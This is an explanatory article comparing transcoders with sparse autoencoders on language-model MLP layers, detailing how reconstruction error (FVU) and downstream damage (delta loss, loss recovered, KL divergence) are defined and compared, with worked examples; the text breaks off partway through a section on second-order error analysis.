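# Fidelity metrics for transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

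## What do sparse autoencoders and transcoders each try to predict?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to make that activity readable. Both express a vector inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a vector and reconstructs it. A transcoder takes in the input to one component of the model, usually an MLP layer, and predicts that component's output. Fidelity metrics measure how accurate these approximations are, either by the error in the vector or by how much worse the language model predicts text when the approximation replaces the original vector.

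### The MLP layer inside a transformer block

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks with two parts each. Attention moves information between tokens, and then the MLP layer, a feedforward network with one hidden layer of neurons, works on each token separately. Write x for the residual stream at one token when it reaches the MLP. The layer computes

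y = MLP(x)

and adds the result to the stream, which leaves the block as x + y. Every later layer works from that sum.

Most models normalise x before the MLP uses it, and Gemma 2 also normalises the MLP's output, so definitions of "input" and "output" need to specify whether each is taken before or after normalisation. In the Pythia models, a family of small open models common in this literature, attention and the MLP read from the same residual stream in parallel, so x is the stream before attention.

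Many neurons in an MLP layer respond to several unrelated things, which makes the layer hard to understand one neuron at a time. The usual explanation is that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. SAEs and transcoders both replace the neurons with a much larger set of hidden units, only a few of which are active on any token.

### The equations

An SAE on the MLP's output has one hidden layer:

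z = σ(W₁y + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

The entries of z are the latents. Each row of W₁ is an encoder direction, which determines how strongly one latent responds, and the matching column of W₂ is the decoder direction that the latent adds to the output. The function σ sets most latents to zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description.

A transcoder differs in one symbol:

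z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

A transcoder's encoder takes x as input, while the target is still y. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train both networks on the same kind of loss, ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared error, the second penalizes the activations z, and λ sets the balance between them.

A skip transcoder, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced, adds a direct linear path around the latents:

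f(x) = W₂·TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip·x + b₂

They add the matrix W_skip because sparse latents limit the transcoder's rank. If a transcoder has 32 active latents, its output is a linear function of x with rank at most 32 while those same latents stay active. A real MLP applies different linear functions in different regions of its input space, and these have a much higher rank. W_skip can model the part of the MLP's behaviour that is linear everywhere, so the latents can model the rest. Paulo and colleagues start W₂ and W_skip at zero and b₂ at the average MLP output, so before training the network outputs that average for every x. The loss is the squared error alone, because TopK enforces sparsity without a penalty.

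In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that responds to the residual stream at one layer may help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Layer TopK* that SAEs, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders have the same encoder and decoder structure and differ only in their inputs and target outputs.

### Three ways to keep most latents at zero

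Ideally the training loss would penalise L0 directly, but a count has no useful gradient. Early SAEs therefore used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, together with the L1 penalty above, the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty is known to make activations too small. Suppose a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1 is exactly the right explanation of a target of length a. Training minimises (a − z)² + λz over the activation z, which gives z = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the latent settles at 1.8, so the output has the right direction but is 10% too short. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions or by weighting each activation by that length.

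*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) introduced TopK to language-model SAEs. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It uses no sparsity penalty and causes no shrinkage, and L0 equals k by construction. Paulo and colleagues' smallest transcoders have 32,768 latents, with k set to 32, 64 or 128, so the sparsest of them activate about one latent in a thousand on each token.

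JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combine JumpReLU with a penalty applied directly to L0. The threshold appears only inside step functions, so a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss on a single token, and the gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change with θ, because some tokens have values close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient of this average from tokens whose values fall within a narrow window around θ, and use the estimate to train θ.

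If four latents have values 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 before σ is applied, ReLU leaves the first three active, while TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 both keep only 3.0 and 1.2. If the values on the next token are 3.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, TopK still keeps two, but JumpReLU keeps only the first. JumpReLU can therefore use more latents on harder tokens, but nobody can set its L0 exactly in advance.

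The choice of sparsity method affects fidelity, and people disagree about which method is best. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B matched TopK SAEs at equal L0 and often did slightly better. Zhuo and colleagues found the reverse when training cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. Their JumpReLU version left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained with 452 active latents per token, while a TopK version with the same k in every layer left 27.6% unexplained with 360. In the JumpReLU version, 41% of the latents had also stopped firing, against 3% with TopK. The networks and penalties differ between the two papers, so both results may well be right. But a gap of more than four points from the sparsity method alone is a reason to distrust any comparison of SAEs and transcoders that uses a different method or L0 for each.

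### Which SAE is the right rival

An SAE's target depends on where in the model it is trained. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every block's attention output and MLP output, and on the residual stream after the block. Dunefsky and colleagues also trained SAEs on the MLP's input. They used these to compare how readable the latents were, because a transcoder's encoder directions are also in the input space. They used SAEs trained on the MLP's output to compare fidelity.

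| Network | Takes in | Should produce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP's input | x | x |
| SAE on the residual stream after the block | x + y | x + y |
| MLP-output SAE | y | y |
| Transcoder | x | y |
| Skip transcoder | x | y |

Only an SAE trained on the MLP output y has the same target as a transcoder. An SAE trained on the MLP input x can reconstruct x well and still lose everything needed to predict y. For example, x might have one component with variance 99 and another with variance 1, and the MLP might respond only to the smaller one. An SAE that reproduces the larger component perfectly but replaces the smaller one with its mean misses only 1% of the variance in x. If the MLP is run on that reconstruction, its output is the same for every token, so all the variation in y is lost. A transcoder could predict y exactly while ignoring the larger component.

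Scores for the residual stream are not comparable with scores for MLP outputs either, even when they measure damage to the whole model. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs at their three sites missed roughly similar shares of variance, yet splicing in the residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the model's prediction loss more than splicing in the others. They conjecture that this is because one layer's output is a small part of the stream. For example, if the stream has variance 100 and the MLP output has variance 4 (illustrative numbers), missing 20% of the variance leaves an error of 20 in the stream that reaches every later layer, compared with 0.8 for the MLP output.

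An MLP-output SAE and a transcoder perform different tasks even when they share a target, the MLP output y. The SAE receives y as input and only has to reconstruct it from a few active latents. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the length of the vector. This does not apply to a transcoder, which receives the MLP input x. Although x determines y, the transcoder has to approximate the MLP's computation with one matrix and one threshold. When researchers splice an MLP-output SAE into the model, the original MLP still runs and the SAE reconstructs its output, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP entirely.

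So a tie on fidelity is a better result for the transcoder than it looks. The transcoder could still score higher than the SAE, because an encoder on x can detect the conditions under which the MLP writes something, whereas an encoder on y has to separate contributions that the MLP has already added together. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

SAE training often starts the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and subtracts the decoder's bias from the input. Lieberum and colleagues dropped both steps for their transcoders because a transcoder's input and output lie in different spaces.

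### Where transcoders came from

The idea behind transcoders circulated informally before anyone tested it at length. Dunefsky and colleagues trace it to a 2023 code library by Li, Marks and Mueller, which called it "MLP stretchers", and to "Predicting Future Activations", a note by Adly Templeton and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The note describes three variants. The first predicts the MLP's neuron activations after the nonlinearity from those before it. The second, now called a transcoder, predicts the MLP layer's output from the residual stream before the layer. The third does the same for attention, but work on it had barely begun. The MLP variants gave interpretable latents, though Templeton and colleagues could not yet say whether these were better or worse than those of ordinary SAEs.

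Researchers were drawn to transcoders by circuit analysis, the attempt to trace which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. An MLP-output SAE can show that the output y contains, say, a surname feature, but not how the layer computed it, because any latent before the MLP affects any latent after it through thousands of neurons whose effect changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish-surname feature that matters for a later feature on one input. Tests on single inputs can't establish whether the Polish-surname feature always triggers the later feature, or whether English surnames also trigger it.

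With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is a simple product: the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. If the dot product is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the contribution is 2. The activation varies from token to token, but the 0.5 is a fact about the weights and holds for every input. (Paths through attention need an extra term, and the method treats attention patterns as fixed.)

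Dunefsky and colleagues published the first detailed evaluation of transcoders, on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues added the skip connection the following year and recommended that researchers switch from MLP-output SAEs to transcoders. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders, with and without the skip connection, for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

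### Why fidelity matters

The product above describes the transcoder, and it describes the language model only to the extent that the two agree. Dunefsky and colleagues warn that the approximation error may lose key information. If a transcoder misses a fifth of what an MLP does, the behaviour under study could lie in that fifth, and the circuit diagram would not show the omission.

A transcoder may also approximate y through a different computation from the MLP's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents closely copy single neurons of the original MLP. The other latents varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix that gives how y responds to small changes in x. An explanation that relies on these other latents may describe the transcoder accurately but misrepresent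 the model. MLP-output SAEs are less prone to this error, if only because they aren't read as accounts of how the MLP computes y from x.

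## How is error in predicting the MLP's output measured?

The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides a network's average squared error by the error of the simplest guess available, which is to output the average of y for every token:

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − E[y]‖²

Here E is an average over tokens, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a vector's coordinates. The denominator is the variance of y. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

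An FVU of 0 means perfect prediction, and an FVU of 1 means that the network does no better than always guessing the mean. Paulo and colleagues' untrained transcoders, which output the mean, score about 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski got scores above 1 when they kept only the most active neurons of the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero, so the pruned output was on average further from y than the mean was.

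The division makes FVU independent of the vectors' scale. Doubling every y and ŷ quadruples the squared error but leaves FVU unchanged. This matters because the lengths of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, as Lieberum and colleagues note. FVU still depends only on the size of the errors, regardless of their effect on later layers. Delta loss measures that effect as the rise in the model's prediction loss when ŷ replaces y.

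FVU is at least a stable metric. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight kinds of test for SAEs. An audit of that suite, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), divided each score's spread across four SAE architectures by its variation between checkpoints of the same training run. The ratio was 14.2 for both squared error and explained variance, the highest of any metric in the suite. But papers compute "FVU", "explained variance" and "normalized MSE" in several ways, and changing the formula can change the score more than changing the network.

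### The baseline

Suppose the MLP's output has variance 4 and a transcoder's average squared error is 0.8. The FVU is 0.8 / 4 = 0.20.

Some papers divide by the average squared length E‖y‖² instead, which amounts to guessing zero rather than the mean. The two denominators differ by the squared length of the mean output, through an identity that *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses to compute the variance:

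E‖y − E[y]‖² = E‖y‖² − ‖E[y]‖²

If the mean output has squared length 4, then E‖y‖² = 4 + 4 = 8, and the same error of 0.8 gives a score of 0.10. With this denominator, a network that always outputs the mean scores 0.50, so it appears to explain half of y even though its output is the same for every token.

When a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE share a target, their errors have the same denominator, so the choice of baseline changes the size of the gap between their scores but not which has the lower error. For example, if a different baseline doubles the denominator, scores of 0.20 and 0.24 become 0.10 and 0.12. When scores come from different papers or layers, the choice of baseline can also change their order, because the mean output may have a large norm in one layer and a small norm in another.

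### Averaging over tokens

FVU is a ratio of two averages. Dividing each token's squared error by its output's squared distance from the mean, and then averaging these ratios, gives a different score. This version gives more weight to tokens whose outputs lie close to the mean and can reverse the ranking of two models.

Take the same output variance of 4, and suppose that half the tokens lie at squared distance 1 from the mean and half at squared distance 7. Two networks make these errors:

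| | Squared error, near tokens | Squared error, far tokens | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Network B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Network A scores better on the ratio of averages, and network B scores better on the average of ratios. The ratio of averages is the better choice because only it is a fraction of the variance, and because a single token very close to the mean can't make it extremely large. Early versions of the SAEBench code nevertheless averaged the per-token ratios. Descriptions of the suite can omit this detail, as in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which specifies only that the variance is computed over tokens. The two versions have tended to be roughly proportional for SAEs at the same layer, but the proportion changes from layer to layer, so a comparison that mixes them is meaningless.

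The result also depends on how the coordinates of the vector are combined. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) computes the explained variance of its linear fits for each coordinate and averages the results. If y had two coordinates with variances 3.6 and 0.4, and a network made squared errors of 0.6 and 0.2 on them, FVU would be 0.8 / 4 = 0.20, but the average of the separate ratios, 0.17 and 0.50, would be 0.33.

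Gao and colleagues use the mean baseline, but before computing errors they subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates and scale the result to length 1. This gives tokens equal weight for the same relative error, whereas in ordinary FVU a token whose vector is ten times as long as another's counts a hundred times as much. They worked on the residual stream, and applying the same scaling to an MLP's output would mean that a transcoder isn't penalized for mispredicting the output's size at each token. Gemma Scope's training code also rescales vectors, but by one fixed number for all tokens, which cancels in the ratio.

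### Which tokens count

A few tokens can dominate the variance. In chat-tuned Gemma 2, the tokens that open every user prompt are the same in every document and have much larger activation norms than ordinary tokens, so Lieberum and colleagues excluded them when training SAEs on that model. Including such tokens can lower FVU even if the network predicts ordinary text no better. Suppose one token in a thousand lies at squared distance 4,000 from the mean, and the network reproduces its activation perfectly because it never varies. This adds 4 to the variance and nothing to the error, so the variance in the running example doubles to about 8 and FVU falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

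Most evaluations exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Karvonen and colleagues exclude them in every SAEBench test, as do both Gemma Scope reports.

Reconstruction error depends on a token's position, even among ordinary tokens. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the error along the sequence for SAEs in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It starts near zero on the first few tokens and rises quickly. For MLP-output SAEs it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly, while for attention SAEs it keeps rising and flattens out after about a hundred. They speculate that much of what MLP layers do is process short local patterns, such as common word sequences, which need little context. Because error varies with position, Engels and colleagues drop the first 200 positions of each 1,024-token text. Gao and colleagues evaluated on 64-token texts, which fall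 entirely within the range that Engels and colleagues discard.

| Work | Baseline | Averaging | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mean | Ratio of averages, on vectors scaled to length 1 | Texts of 64 tokens |
| Karvonen and colleagues, early code | Mean | Average of per-token ratios | No start, end or padding tokens |
| Lieberum and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues | Mean | Ratio of averages | Texts of 1,024 tokens; no start, end or padding tokens |
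| Engels and colleagues | Mean | Explained variance per coordinate, then averaged | Only tokens after position 200 |

### Before or after the norm

Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The FVU depends on whether the target is taken before or after this step.

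If a prediction points in exactly the right direction but is 10% too short on every token, its squared error before the norm is 1% of E‖y‖². In the running example, this is 0.08, which gives an FVU of 0.02. After the norm, the error is zero because RMSNorm removes differences in scale. The norm also gives all tokens' vectors similar lengths, so tokens on which the MLP writes a long vector no longer dominate the average.

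Both Gemma Scope reports place the MLP-output SAEs after this norm. For the transcoders they specify the input, which is x just after the norm that precedes the MLP, but they describe the target only as the MLP's output. Anyone who compares FVUs between the two sets of networks should first check in the released weights that the targets are the same vector. (A similar question arises when someone adds x to a skip transcoder's target to make it predict the residual stream, since this changes the denominator.)

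### Same target, different task

Even with the same target, formula and tokens, an MLP-output SAE and a transcoder perform different tasks. The difference is clearest without a sparsity limit. If the MLP output y has d coordinates, an SAE with 2d ReLU latents can copy it exactly. For each coordinate, one latent carries the positive part and another carries the negative part, and the decoder recombines them. At most d latents are active at once. The SAE's task is difficult only because it must use far fewer than d active latents.

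A transcoder has to approximate the MLP using latents that each threshold one weighted sum of the coordinates of x. In a gated MLP, the type Gemma uses, each neuron passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Thresholded sums can approximate this product over a limited range but never equal it, so some error remains at any finite width, even with every latent active.

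A transcoder can need more latents than an SAE to reconstruct the same output. For example, if the layer writes a direction v whenever exactly one of two features is present in x, an SAE needs only one latent, which detects v in y. A transcoder needs two latents that both write v, because no threshold on a single weighted sum of x can separate "exactly one" from both "neither" and "both". L0 is the same, but the transcoder uses twice as many dictionary latents.

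An MLP's output can also be easier to predict from its input x than to reconstruct from the output itself. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories with a TopK step built into its MLPs. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active, so its output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of one layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8. The transcoder reached a normalized error of 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE, even though it couldn't see the output it had to predict. It also had lower error in every other setting they tried, including k = 4, k = 16 and two other sparsity methods.

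One possible reason is interference between the output vectors. The output has 256 coordinates, so if the 8,192 vectors pointed in random directions, two of them would typically have a cosine of about 1/16, positive or negative. An SAE latent that should be inactive therefore picks up a little of each of the eight active vectors. If the eight activations were equal, the largest of these thousands of false signals would be about two-thirds the size of a true one, so weak contributions are easy to miss. The transcoder avoids this interference because it can learn the same weighted sums of x that the layer uses.

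That is also why the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. An MLP that computes one weighted sum per neuron and keeps the top eight already has the form of a transcoder. Changing k or the sparsity method alters the cut-off but not that form, whereas the MLPs of most language models are dense and many are gated. The experiment does refute the idea that an SAE must score better because its input is the MLP output it has to reconstruct.

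Korznikov and colleagues instead favour the explanation that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but not the ones the layer uses. The SAE's decoder directions did match the true vectors less well than the transcoder's, with an average best cosine of 0.465 against 0.709. So the SAE's extra error could come from poor directions, an encoder that activates the wrong latents, or both.

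### Poor directions and missed codes

FVU can be split along these lines. Freeze the decoder, and for each token let ŷ* be the closest approximation to y that the decoder can produce with at most k active latents. Then

E‖y − ŷ‖² = E‖y − ŷ*‖² + (E‖y − ŷ‖² − E‖y − ŷ*‖²)

The first term on the right is the error that the decoder's directions make unavoidable at this sparsity. The bracket is the error that the encoder adds by not choosing the best activations. This is called the amortization gap, because a trained encoder spreads the computation of searching for activations over all tokens instead of solving for each token separately. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best activations for every vector. A single linear step with a threshold usually can't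 do this.

Nobody can compute ŷ* exactly at realistic sizes, because there are roughly 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose 60 latents out of 16,384. Researchers instead use greedy searches, which add latents step by step according to how well they fit the remaining error. Such a search can miss the best code, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap.

An encoder can activate the wrong latents or give the right ones the wrong strength. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained encoder with one of these searches, orthogonal matching pursuit, on SAEs whose latents each connect to only a few coordinates. About 82% of the latents they chose were the same. The search lowered relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to recomputing the activations by least squares.

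Engels and colleagues ran the test on much larger SAEs, the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token. They first fitted a linear map from the SAE's input to its error vector. Across all the SAEs in their study, these maps predicted 15% to 72% of the error's variance. They then added the map's prediction to the SAE's output and called the remaining error "nonlinear error".

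At layer 20, total FVU followed the curve 0.186 + 2.708·W^(−0.317), where W is the number of latents. That gives about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. The paper attributes the part that shrinks with width to features the smaller SAEs have not yet learned. Nonlinear error stayed near 0.122 at every width, so by this fit, more than half of the million-latent SAE's error is nonlinear error that extra latents do not reduce.

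Engels and colleagues then replaced the encoder with a greedy search called gradient pursuit. They kept the decoder frozen and let the search use as many latents on each token as the encoder had used. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and nonlinear error fell only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.117. They suspect that the search mainly corrects easy mistakes such as shrinkage, since the original reconstructions were about 10% too short.

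Most of the measured error in these SAEs comes from the directions and the sparsity limit, and little comes from the encoder. I would not assume the same proportions for MLP-output SAEs without measuring them, because the SAEs measured here reconstruct the residual stream instead.

Freezing the decoder also hides part of the encoder's influence, because the decoder learned its directions alongside that encoder. In tests on artificial data, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that training with a more powerful encoder, or with a full search, recovered the true dictionary about 10% better than a standard SAE did. The encoder may therefore cause some of the error that the split assigns to the directions.

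Engels and colleagues tested only SAEs, so what follows for transcoders is an inference from the definitions. One could run the same search on a transcoder's frozen decoder to find the k latents that best reconstruct y, then compare the result with the transcoder's prediction from x. For a skip transcoder, one would first subtract the skip path's output from y. The error left after the search would again be due to the decoder's directions. But the gap between the search's error and the transcoder's would reflect not only the ordinary difficulty of finding a sparse code in one step, but also the difficulty of computing the MLP's function from x.

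A third measurement could separate these two sources of error. It uses a new SAE-style encoder, trained to read y while the transcoder's decoder stays frozen. Suppose the transcoder's FVU is 0.20, the new encoder lowers it to 0.15, and the search lowers it to 0.12. Then 0.12 comes from the decoder's directions, 0.03 from one-step encoding, and 0.05 from reading x instead of y. An MLP-output SAE might also have an FVU of 0.20, with 0.17 from its directions and 0.03 from its encoder. The transcoder would then have the better dictionary despite the equal FVU.

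The search would not produce a better transcoder, because it needs y as an input, and computing y requires running the MLP that the transcoder should replace. A more flexible encoder that takes x as input could in principle close the gap, but it would lose the simple product of activation and weights that makes transcoders useful for circuit analysis, because that product depends on the encoder being a single linear step.

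## How is the damage to the model's predictions measured?

FVU measures the size of the errors in ŷ, but later layers may amplify one error and barely respond to another of the same size. To measure the effect on the model's predictions, researchers splice the substitute into the running model, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token predictions with those of the intact model.

### Splicing, step by step

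For a transcoder or an MLP-output SAE at one layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on a text and record its next-token probabilities at each position.
2. Run the model on the same text again, up to the chosen MLP layer.
3. Compute ŷ at every token, from y for an MLP-output SAE or from x for a transcoder.
4. Add ŷ to the residual stream in place of y, so that the stream leaves the block as x + ŷ.
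5. Run all the later layers as usual and compare the new predictions with the recorded ones.

The error e = ŷ − y enters the residual stream in step 4. Attention in later layers can carry it to other positions, so an error at one token may worsen the prediction at another. Gao and colleagues found an example at the first token of a text, where the residual stream is often more than ten times as long as elsewhere. Their SAEs reconstructed these first tokens unusually well by normalized error, yet the loss and KL there were worse than at other positions. They suggest that the very long vector matters for predictions at other tokens. An evaluation that leaves the first token's activation intact may therefore show less damage than one that replaces it.

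Both runs need the same text because the damage is usually a small difference between two large numbers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens for this test, or 128,000 tokens. If the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 3, two runs on different samples of that size would typically differ by about 0.012 through chance. On identical text, most of that variation cancels.

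### Scores based on the loss

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.00 and the spliced model 3.03. For comparison, suppose the loss is 3.10 when the layer outputs its average y at every token (mean ablation) and 3.50 when it outputs zero (zero ablation).

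| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta loss | 3.03 − 3.00 | 0.03 nats |
| Percentage loss increase | 0.03 / 3.00 | 1% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | (3.10 − 3.03) / (3.10 − 3.00) | 70% |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | (3.50 − 3.03) / (3.50 − 3.00) | 94% |

A delta loss of 0.03 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 3%, since e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.97. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compares SAE designs on GPT-2 small using the percentage increase in loss, which also depends on how predictable the text is. On repetitive text with an intact loss of 1.00, a delta loss of 0.03 would be a 3% increase.

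### Which ablation is the fair baseline?

The difference between 70% and 94% comes entirely from the choice of ablation. Under zero ablation the block passes on only x, while under mean ablation it also passes on the MLP's mean output, which is the same for every token. A substitute that always outputs this mean therefore scores 0% against mean ablation but (3.50 − 3.10) / 0.50 = 80% against zero ablation. FVU also gives credit for outputting the mean when its denominator is E‖y‖² instead of the variance.

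Zero ablation is nevertheless common. Karvonen and colleagues use it to define loss recovered in SAEBench, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still used it in 2026. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues for mean ablation because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Part of the loss under zero ablation comes from this unusual input rather than the missing information, so the ablated model looks worse than it should and the SAE looks better.

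SAE researchers argued about the choice of baseline in April 2024, in the comments on the announcement of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Leo Gao asked why the paper used zero ablation, which completely wrecked the loss in Gao's own experiments. Gao guessed that on that scale GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss while having a tiny fraction of its abilities. Neel Nanda, a co-author, agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. But Nanda thought the choice made no difference to the paper, which compared two types of SAE. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, said they had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. It was also easier to explain, because mean ablation requires saying which data the mean comes from.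 The revised paper gave the raw losses so that readers could rescale them.

Nanda's point holds whenever two substitutes are spliced into the same place in the same model and evaluated on the same text, as with a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE at one layer. Both are then scored against the same intact and ablated losses, so the one with the lower delta loss also has the higher loss recovered. The point may not hold between layers. If splicing raises the loss by 0.03 at a layer where ablation raises it by 0.50, the loss recovered is 94%. If splicing raises the loss by 0.01 at a layer where ablation raises it by 0.05, the loss recovered is 80%, although the damage is a third as large.

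The ratio also becomes unstable at layers where ablation barely raises the loss. If mean ablation raised the loss only to 3.01, the spliced loss of 3.03 would score −200%. At high percentages, large relative differences look small. With zero ablation as the baseline, a rise from 94% to 97% means the damage has halved.

### Converting lost loss into lost compute

Readers can't judge from any of these scores whether 0.03 nats is a lot. Gao and colleagues propose estimating how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced one. When they spliced their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4's residual stream, it scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

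The two figures are compatible because large savings in compute cost little in loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a model family's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is pretraining compute. A model with loss L then matches one trained with (L/3.00)^(−20) of the intact model's compute:

| Run | Loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 100% |
| Spliced | 3.03 | 82% |
| Mean-ablated | 3.10 | 52% |
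| Zero-ablated | 3.50 | 5% |

So a substitute for a single layer can recover 94% of the loss and still leave the model predicting only as well as one trained with almost a fifth less compute.

The conversion requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way, and a reliable curve through their losses. Conmy objected in the same exchange that the score therefore takes a lot of compute and can't be calculated from the SAE alone, and Nanda added that precise scaling laws are hard to obtain. Gao answered that the smaller models take little compute by comparison and often exist already. Two models with equal loss also don't necessarily have the same abilities. A spliced GPT-4 may keep some skills that no model trained on a tenth of the compute has, and lack others that such a model has.

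### What the average loss can hide

All the scores so far depend only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If p is the intact model's next-token distribution and q the spliced model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Researchers average the result over positions. KL is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative.

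Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, to which the intact model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spliced model 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, both runs have the same loss, so delta loss is zero. KL is 0.3·log 3 + 0.2·log 0.5 ≈ 0.19, because the splice moved 0.2 of the total probability from the second token to the third.

Delta loss can also miss damage because increases and decreases in loss at different positions cancel. In an example with only two possible tokens, splicing halves the probability of the correct token from 0.50 to 0.25 at one position, which raises the loss by 0.69, and doubles it from 0.25 to 0.50 at another, which lowers the loss by 0.69. Delta loss over the two positions is zero, but the KL values are 0.14 and 0.13, which can't cancel because KL is never negative.

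*Copy Suppression* (2023) found this effect in a real model. The study examined an attention head in GPT-2 small that mostly lowers the probability of words already present in the text, and replaced it with a reduced version that keeps only this behaviour. The reduced head recovered 82% of the original's effect when measured by the net change in loss relative to mean ablation, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change at each token. The paper attributes the lower figure to a minority of tokens with large changes, on which the head is not very useful to the model.

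An identity shows what separates the two metrics. If d(v) is the true frequency of the next token in a given context, the expected delta loss is

ΔL = KL(p‖q) + Σ [d(v) − p(v)] log [p(v) / q(v)]

If the intact model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the second term is zero and delta loss equals KL on average. Otherwise the term can be positive or negative. If a substitute happens to correct one of the model's mistakes, the correction lowers delta loss but raises KL.

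Whether a substitute deserves the penalty depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to explain what the model does must account for its mistakes as well as its successes, which favours KL. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024), a widely discussed post, recommends KL over loss recovered, but one commenter doubted that a substitute should be so faithful. The commenter argued that a drop in the probability of the correct token is probably a sign of lost behaviour, while shifts among the other tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain. However, the commenter conceded that cases in which the model is confidently wrong are harder to dismiss.

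Top-1 agreement, a cruder measure, is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token. It is easy to understand and suits uses that always take the model's most likely token. But it ignores everything except which token ranks first. If two tokens' probabilities change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, that counts as a disagreement, although KL is below 0.001. A fall in the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as agreement, although KL is 0.23.

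### Why equal errors do unequal damage

For small errors, a second-order expansion of the loss gives

ΔL ≈ E[gᵀe + ½eᵀHe]

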